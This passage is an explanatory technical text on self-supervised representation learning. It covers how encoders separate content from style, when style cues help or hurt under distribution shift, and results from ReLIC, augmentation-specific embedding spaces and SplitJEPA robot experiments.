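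| Share of training examples with a tied appearance | Ordinary network | Network with a narrow shared code | Network trained to ignore appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |
| 95% | 0.0026 | 0.0049 | 0.0021 |
| 100% | 0.1816 | 0.1637 | 0.0020 |

Exceptions in 5% of the examples prevented most of the failure. Without any exceptions, the ordinary network's error was about 70 times as large. Adding more examples doesn't help in that case, because a network that uses the appearance makes the same predictions on every example as one that uses the event. Forcing the information through a narrow code didn't help either, because the appearance is as compact a summary as the event.

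A tag, watermark or compression trace that both views share in every pair can also be a shortcut. Collecting ten times as many tagged photographs would not remove it. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) similarly argues that what audio embeddings learn depends on the features that distinguish the examples, not on the amount of data.

An engineer who knows about a cue such as a watermark can turn it into style by covering it with a different random watermark in each view. Another option is to add a reconstruction loss, which can preserve the features that the watermark would otherwise displace. Robinson and colleagues' theorem about shared features suggests filling each batch with images that have the same watermark, so that it can't help to identify the partner. For hospital markers, that would mean taking each batch from a single hospital, although the encoder might then also discard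 real differences between the hospitals' patients.

Misleading cues are much harder to deal with when nobody has noticed them. Xu and colleagues proved that making a network ignore some misleading cues can leave it dependent on others. They could not find a method that worked when the misleading cue was unknown.

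## Should style be discarded or kept when it helps predict the label?

Suppose that a label $y$ depends on content $c$ and on something unobserved, $e$, and that in the training data a style variable $s$ follows the label closely:

$$y=c+e,\qquad s=y+n.$$

For example, suppose a hospital uses a scanner that produces brighter images for its sicker patients. Then $y$ could be how ill a patient is, $c$ what an X-ray shows of the lungs, and $s$ the brightness of the image. Let $c$, $e$ and $n$ be independent with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 0.25.

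Content alone predicts $y$ with a mean squared error of 1, and style alone with an error of 0.25. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its error, which gives the predictor $0.2c+0.8s$, with an error of 0.2. The argument that content is sufficient doesn't apply here, because it depends on style adding nothing once content is known.

Now suppose that another hospital uses the brighter scanner for its healthier patients, so that $s=-y+n$. The predictor's error becomes

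$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1.6c+1.8e-0.8n)^2\big]=2.56+3.24+0.16=5.96,$$

while the error from content alone is still 1.

Between these extremes, let $s=\gamma y+n$. The error of $0.2c+0.8s$ is then $1.28\gamma^2-2.88\gamma+1.8$, which is below 1 when $\gamma$ is between about 0.32 and 1.93. Using style therefore reduces the error even if its link with the label loses up to two thirds of its strength. If the link either stays the same or reverses completely, using style gives a lower average error if the link reverses in fewer than about 14% of hospitals.

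### The worst case

An engineer who knows nothing about the next hospital might want the predictor whose worst possible error is smallest. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved that this predictor uses content alone, under three conditions:

1. Given some set of features (here, the content), the label has the same distribution in every training environment.
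2. The same is true in the test environment.
3. The label is a linear function of those features plus independent noise.

They also proved a version without the third condition. All the other features may relate to the label in any way at test time.

The proof takes any test environment and builds a worse one. It keeps the joint distribution of content and label, and it keeps the overall distribution of style, but it draws each example's style at random, independently of the rest. The conditions allow this environment, and style contains no information in it. In the hospital example, a predictor $ac+ws$ then has an error of

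$$(1-a)^2+1+2.25w^2,$$

which is at least 1 and equals 1 only for content alone. For $0.2c+0.8s$ it is 3.08.

This result concerns the worst case, and content alone can be a poor choice on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also analysed average error in a model like the hospital example, where each environment draws its own $\gamma$ at random. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, a least-squares fit to the pooled training data does no better on average than content alone, and usually does worse, because a few training environments can share a link between style and label by chance. If the mean isn't zero, content alone is better only when $\gamma$ varies enough. For example, if $\gamma$ has mean 1, the predictor $0.2c+0.8s$ has an average error of $0.2+1.28\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)$, so content alone is better once the standard deviation of $\gamma$ exceeds 0.79.

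Their experiments are consistent with this. They predicted the activity of yeast genes from the activity of other genes, and tested each prediction on an experiment that had deleted one of the predictor genes. When the deleted gene was a cause of the target, ordinary regression on the pooled data worked well. When it was only correlated with the target, pooling sometimes led to severe errors, and selecting features with a stable relation to the target reduced them. On the School dataset, a standard benchmark, selecting stable features made no difference, probably because the environments were too similar.

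No training data can confirm the second condition, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about new environments without an assumption of this kind. Causal knowledge can make the condition plausible. If the label arises from its direct causes in the same way in every environment, those causes satisfy the condition, even if everything else about the environments differs.

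In self-supervised learning, the augmentations determine which features count as content, and they may not meet the theorem's conditions. If no augmentation changes the background, the encoder can keep it, even if its correlation with the label reverses in a new environment. The theorem supports discarding style only when the augmentations vary the features whose relation to the label changes between environments.

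### Tests under changed conditions

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, based their training method, ReLIC, on the assumption that style is independent of content and has no effect on the label. ReLIC adds a penalty to the contrastive loss. For each image, the encoder assigns every candidate a probability of being its partner, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities under different augmentations.

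ReLIC penalises some dependence on style that InfoNCE does not. Suppose the encoder gives a car's true partner a probability of 0.7 whatever the car's colour. The remaining 0.3 goes to another red car if the augmentation makes the car red, and to a blue car if it makes it blue. InfoNCE has the same value in both cases because it depends only on the partner's probability. ReLIC's penalty is positive because the other probabilities change.

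Mitrovic and colleagues also give a reason why learning to tell individual images apart should help with broader tasks. The probability that an animal is a dog is the sum of the probabilities of all the dog breeds, so if style doesn't affect the prediction of any breed, it can't affect the prediction of "dog" either. Telling individual images apart is the finest possible version of such a task, so the same reasoning applies when images are grouped into broader classes. Mitrovic and colleagues assume that style has no effect on the label. They also assume that style is independent of content, which isn't true of the scanner in the hospital example.

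They trained linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on two altered versions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with noise and other corruptions, and its score is a scaled error. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-R | Corruption error on ImageNet-C |
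|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81.7% | 87.5 |
| ReLIC | 77.4% | 76.4 |
| BYOL | 77.0% | 72.3 |
| ReLIC with a slowly updated copy, as in BYOL | 76.2% | 70.8 |
| Trained with labels | 63.9% | 76.7 |

ReLIC did much better than SimCLR on corrupted images, although its accuracy on ordinary images was only one point higher (70.3% against 69.3%). The penalty therefore seems to have improved robustness specifically. ReLIC's advantage over BYOL was much smaller. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), a follow-up, keeps the same two-part objective.

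On paintings and cartoons, the network trained with labels did far better than every self-supervised one. This may be because the crops, blur and colour changes used in self-supervised training resemble corruptions more than a change of medium. An encoder trained to ignore some kinds of style may still be sensitive to others.

Content can change too. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested more than 2,000 models on images with known factors. They trained on some values of the factors and tested on others:

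- *Composition* tests new combinations. A model might train on small hearts and large squares and then meet small squares and large hearts.
- *Interpolation* tests values that lie between those in the training data.
- *Extrapolation* tests values beyond them, such as large objects after training on small and medium ones.

All 17 approaches performed poorly, including networks trained with labels and networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. When a factor took a value outside its training range, the models tended to predict a value inside that range, such as medium for a large object. Performance also fell sharply from artificial images to more realistic ones. Predictions of the other factors stayed fairly accurate as long as only one factor was outside its range.

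The benchmark didn't include contrastive methods such as SimCLR, but the same difficulty applies to them. Schott and colleagues point out that identifiability theorems cover only the training distribution. An encoder that recovers size perfectly for every object up to medium size can still give an arbitrary output for a large one, even if it ignores colour.

Newer results give little sign that robustness has to reduce ordinary accuracy. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) compared InfoNCE with a loss based on average precision, a measure of ranking quality. The encoder that did better on ordinary test images was also at least as good on shifted ones. The two goals do conflict in the hospital example, where ignoring style raises the error from 0.2 to 1 when there is no shift. Shifted image collections may contain few correlations that reverse as completely as the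 one in that example. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, a method trained on pairs of different images whose factors naturally vary captured fine details of faces and generalised to shifted data.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a scene will develop. It trains each model on one rendering of a scene, then tests it on new values of one factor at a time, such as the colour of an object, the camera or the lighting. This is more informative than an overall score on a shifted dataset, which can't show which change caused a failure.

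### When style is worth using

Style is worth keeping when the label depends on it directly and the relation is stable. For example, colour helps to identify flowers, and an encoder that ignores colour permanently loses this information. Style can also be worth keeping when its relation to the label is unstable, as with the scanner's brightness, if the engineer can find out how that relation has changed.

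At the second hospital, brightness is as informative as it was at the first. The best predictor there is $0.2c-0.8s$, and its error is 0.2 again. The engineer doesn't even need labels to discover the reversal, because in this model style is related to content only through the label:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(c,s)=\operatorname{Cov}(c,\gamma(c+e)+n)=\gamma .$$

The covariance between content and brightness is 1 at the first hospital and $-1$ at the second. The worst-case theorem applies only to fixed predictors, so it doesn't rule out this approach, which adapts to the test data. But if the scanner's effect on brightness also depended directly on how the lungs look, the covariance would be misleading.

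Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, develop this idea for classification. Their standard example is telling cows from camels, where the animal is content and the background is "bias", their term for style that varies with the environment. They show that the background can improve predictions whenever it still depends on the label once the content is known. If the two are independent given the label, the prediction splits into two parts:

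$$\operatorname{logit}p(y\mid c,b)=\operatorname{logit}p(y\mid b)+\big[\operatorname{logit}p(y\mid c)-\operatorname{logit}p(y)\big],$$

where $b$ is the background, $y$ stands for "cow", and the logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The part in brackets measures how much the animal's appearance favours a cow. It stays the same even if cows become rarer, because a cow still looks like a cow. Only the first term needs to adapt.

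Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a blurred animal standing on grass looks 60% likely to be a cow before the grass is considered. If 90% of the animals on grass are cows, the probability that it is a cow rises to 93%. In a region where only 10% of the animals on grass are cows, it falls to 14%.

To learn the new meaning of grass without labels, the engineer can classify the new images by content alone and treat the results as provisional labels. Some will be wrong, but the error rates are known from training. If a fraction $h_1$ of cows and a fraction $h_0$ of camels get the correct provisional label $\hat y$, then

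$$p(\text{cow}\mid b)=\frac{p(\hat y=\text{cow}\mid b)+h_0-1}{h_0+h_1-1}.$$

For example, suppose both rates are 0.8 and the classifier labels 74% of the animals on grass "cow". The formula gives $0.54/0.6=0.9$, so the true share is 90%. A mediocre content classifier can therefore be enough if there are many images to average over. The method breaks down as content becomes uninformative. Li and colleagues bound the error of the corrected prediction by terms that grow like $1/(h_0+h_1-1)^2$, which becomes 36 times larger when both rates fall from 0.8 to 0.55.

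This correction comes from an earlier method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which assumes that $p(y\mid c)$ is the same everywhere. Li and colleagues allow class frequencies to change, and add predictors for different environments, which they weight by the background. The table compares average accuracy on kinds of picture absent from training.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
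| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 67.6% | 40.9% |
| SFB | 81.2% | 69.6% | 43.5% |
| GMDG (best other method) | 81.5% | 71.7% | 44.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 83.4% | 72.0% | 44.8% |

The method had the best average on all three collections, but on two of them it led GMDG by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The results also don't test the theory closely. To separate content from bias, the theory requires at least one more environment than there are bias variables. PACS has three training environments once one is held out, which is enough for only two bias variables. The method is also supervised and needs labels for both the class and the environment.

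### One embedding space for each augmentation

All of this requires an embedding that contains style and keeps it separate from content. Many augmentation-aware methods only ensure that the embedding contains style. One approach trains a network to predict the augmentation settings from the embeddings, such as how far the hue has shifted between two views. The embeddings then have to contain hue, but the same coordinates can also encode content. Giving the network the known change as an input, as several methods in *seq-JEPA* do, has a similar effect.

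Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, use several embedding spaces instead. Suppose the augmentations are colour changes and rotations. The method makes three kinds of pair:

1. Both the colour change and the rotation differ between the views, so the views share only content. A content space aligns these pairs.
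2. The views have the same colour change and different rotations. A colour space aligns these pairs.
3. The views have the same rotation and different colour changes. A rotation space aligns these pairs.

Alignment alone would let the colour space hold content as well as colour, since its pairs share both. The method therefore maximises the joint entropy of all the spaces, which discourages storing the same information in more than one. In practice, a separate entropy term for the content space ensures that content is stored there rather than spread across the other spaces.

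By the theorem, ideal training puts the content block in the content space and each style variable in its own space, up to an invertible map. The theorem requires the usual smooth, invertible renderer and a known number of content variables. Each augmentation must affect only one style variable, and the content and all the styles must be independent after augmentation.

The new part of the proof shows why the colour space excludes content. At the optimum, the outputs of all the spaces are jointly uniform over a cube, so the colour output is independent of the content output, and hence of content itself. For any fixed content, the colour output is therefore uniform between 0 and 1. A smooth function of one variable can achieve this only by computing the colour's percentile, counted from one end or the other, because output values would be concentrated wherever the function changed direction.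 The result is the same for every content, so the output depends on colour alone.

This argument requires the content output to determine the content completely. Cai and colleagues object that an evenly spread output guarantees only local recovery. Their objection therefore affects the separation of style here, although it did not in the original theorem.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. It holds if the augmentation replaces an object's hue with a random one. If the augmentation only shifts the hue, and long objects tend to be blue, hue still depends on shape afterwards. Eastwood and colleagues consider such dependence the most realistic case, and suspect that the method would then recover the part of style that content doesn't explain. In the hospital example, that part is $s-c$. A predictor using $c$ and $s-c$ would do as well at the first hospital as one using $c$ and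 $s$, because $0.2c+0.8s=c+0.8(s-c)$.

#### Removing style from the content space

Eastwood and colleagues first tested whether one space can hold only content, using a coloured version of dSprites with shape as the content. With the standard SimCLR weights, a linear probe predicted the style factors with an average $R^2$ of 0.75 after weak augmentations and 0.38 after strong ones. When they raised the weight on alignment until the views' representations were nearly identical, the scores fell to 0.08 and 0.04. Shape was perfectly predictable throughout. In simulated data, the same change also stopped spare coordinates from encoding style.

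The earlier calculation for a spare coordinate suggests that this shouldn't work so well. With a weight of $\lambda$ on alignment, the loss $2\lambda k^2-\log k$ is smallest at $k=1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, so even a weight of 100 leaves style at a twentieth of its natural scale, and a probe could magnify it. SimCLR probably behaves differently because a tiny variation barely increases its smoothed estimate of entropy, so beyond some weight the encoder gets a lower loss by dropping style altogether.

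#### Results on photographs

On ImageNet, Eastwood and colleagues grouped the augmentations into spatial ones (crops and flips) and appearance ones (colour changes, greyscale and blur). They used the new objective either to fine-tune a SimCLR network or to train one from scratch, then fitted linear predictors for 13 other tasks. The columns for spatial tasks, such as locating a bird in a picture, give $R^2$ as a percentage. The other columns give accuracy, except for the average, which combines both measures.

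| Training | Features | ImageNet | Spatial tasks | Appearance tasks | Flowers | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | After the head | 56.5 | 23.8 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuned | After the head | 57.8 | 24.4 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 48.8 |
| From scratch | After the head | 49.0 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 |
| SimCLR | Before the head | 68.1 | 51.9 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Before the head | 67.9 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 93.5 | 69.0 |
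| From scratch | Before the head | 61.7 | 47.1 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 62.6 |

"After the head" means the output of the projection head, where the loss applies. There, training from scratch raised the average over the 13 tasks but lowered the ImageNet score by 7.5 points. The spatial tasks improved greatly, while the appearance tasks got worse, including flowers, the usual example for keeping colour. The gain therefore came from spatial information, and the experiment doesn't show that a separate space for appearance helps.

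Before the head, the advantage disappeared. Fine-tuning changed the average by 0.1 points, and training from scratch lowered it by 6.3.

### Why the layer before the projection head keeps more style

The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of objective. Ordinary SimCLR classified flowers with 66.8% accuracy from the output of the projection head and 93.5% from the features before it. Colour can't explain the whole gap, because nearly every task improved with the earlier features. Accuracy on types of aircraft, for example, rose from 14.6% to 50.9%. Still, Rusak and colleagues' tests for augmentations confirm that the earlier layer holds more style.

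For example, suppose the encoder produces the features $(c,s)$ and the head combines them into $c+0.5s$. The style term makes the outputs for the two views differ. Training can remove this term by erasing $s$ from the features or by reducing the head's weight on $s$ to zero. Both give the output $c$ and the same loss.

If the head's weight on $s$ reaches zero first, the loss stops affecting $s$ in the features, because the gradient for each feature is the gradient for the output multiplied by the head's weight on that feature. A deep head can also stop the loss from affecting more complicated features. The head can remove information but can't add any, so the features before it contain at least as much information about style as its output does.

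This explains why the features can keep style, but not why training so often has this result. In these experiments, the head had layers of 8,196 numbers, compared with 2,048 features before it, so a narrow output isn't the reason. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that their results raise further questions about what the head does.

It also means that the theorems apply to a different vector from the one people use. They prove that style is absent from the output the loss is applied to, but engineers usually remove the head and keep the features before it. Those features are good for classifying flowers. However, they bring back the risk in the hospital example, because a classifier trained on them can put a large weight on a style variable whose link with the label later reverses. To prevent that, the engineer has to know which directions contain style.

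### SplitJEPA

*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds those directions in two steps. The first step trains on pairs in which every factor fluctuates between views, such as successive moments of a video. By LeJEPA's theorem, ideal training on such pairs recovers independent Gaussian factors up to a rotation or reflection. The second step trains one block of the embedding to agree across pairs that have exactly the same content but differ in style.

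With one content factor and one style factor, the first step leaves

$$r_1=c\cos\theta+s\sin\theta,\qquad r_2=-c\sin\theta+s\cos\theta$$

for some unknown angle $\theta$. If $r_1$ is the content block, its disagreement across the second kind of pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-\tilde r_1)^2\big]=\sin^2\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\tilde s)^2\big].$$

This is zero only if $\sin\theta=0$. Then $r_1$ contains only content, so $r_2$ contains only style. With more factors, the content and style blocks each match the true ones up to a rotation or reflection within the block.

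The second step needs *full-rank variation*: every linear combination of the style factors must change in at least some of the pairs. Changing the camera in some pairs and the lighting in others is enough, but always changing the brightness of object and background by the same amount is not. Unlike the condition of von Kügelgen and colleagues, full-rank variation allows styles to change in fixed steps, because the first step has already made the embedding linear, and a linear function can't vary between steps and return to the same value at each one.

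If the content block agrees only approximately, a bound limits the leak. Let $\varepsilon$ be the expected squared disagreement and $\mu$ the smallest mean squared change in any direction of style. The total weight of style in the content block (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients) is then at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.1 when $\mu=1$ and 1 when $\mu=0.01$. A bound of 1 rules out nothing in the two-factor example. The bound also assumes that the first step succeeded exactly.

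In a simulation that thoroughly mixed four content and four style factors, linear probes recovered each group from its own block with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Without the second step, the scores were 0.68, although the whole embedding contained the same information. Randomly re-pairing the views gave 0.66. In another simulation, a more strongly nonlinear renderer lowered the recovery of all the factors from 0.998 to 0.877, and the content block contained more style information. The separation therefore depends on how well the first step works.

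#### Robots under a changed camera and lighting

Hua and colleagues then trained simulated robots to push a cube to a goal, or to pick it up and carry it there. Each task had 800 demonstrations. Some pairs showed the same moment from two cameras. Others came from different demonstrations with the same starting position and goal, which the researchers could match only approximately. At test time, they turned the main camera by 10 degrees, dimmed the lights to 60%, or did both. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the cube came within 10 cm of the goal.

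| Features | Push: unchanged | Push: camera | Push: lighting | Push: both | Pick: unchanged | Pick: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directly from images | 98.0 | 12.8 | 98.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| R3M, a pretrained robot encoder | 97.7 | 48.0 | 90.7 | 25.8 | 32.0 | 10.0 |
| LeJEPA | 67.3 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| SplitJEPA, content block | 99.3 | 71.5 | 99.7 | 64.5 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
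| SplitJEPA, both blocks | 99.3 | 75.3 | 98.3 | 70.2 | 46.3 | 30.3 |

Three methods pushed the cube almost perfectly under the original conditions, and the extent of their differences showed only when the camera changed. The agreement term accounts for much of SplitJEPA's advantage. Without it, the content block's success rate at pushing with both changes fell from 64.5% to 15.7%. Picking up the cube remained difficult for every method. Both tasks are small simulations, and Hua and colleagues name scale as the main limitation.

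Keeping the style block changed these results by no more than the variation between training runs. To test whether the robots used the block at all, Hua and colleagues added noise to it alone. With noise of twice the block's normal standard deviation, robots that received both blocks kept only 44% of their usual success rate at pushing and 30% at picking. Robots that received only the content block were unaffected because the noise never reached them. The robots with both blocks had therefore learned to rely on style, but turning the camera and dimming the lights did not change the style block in a way that noticeably reduced their success.
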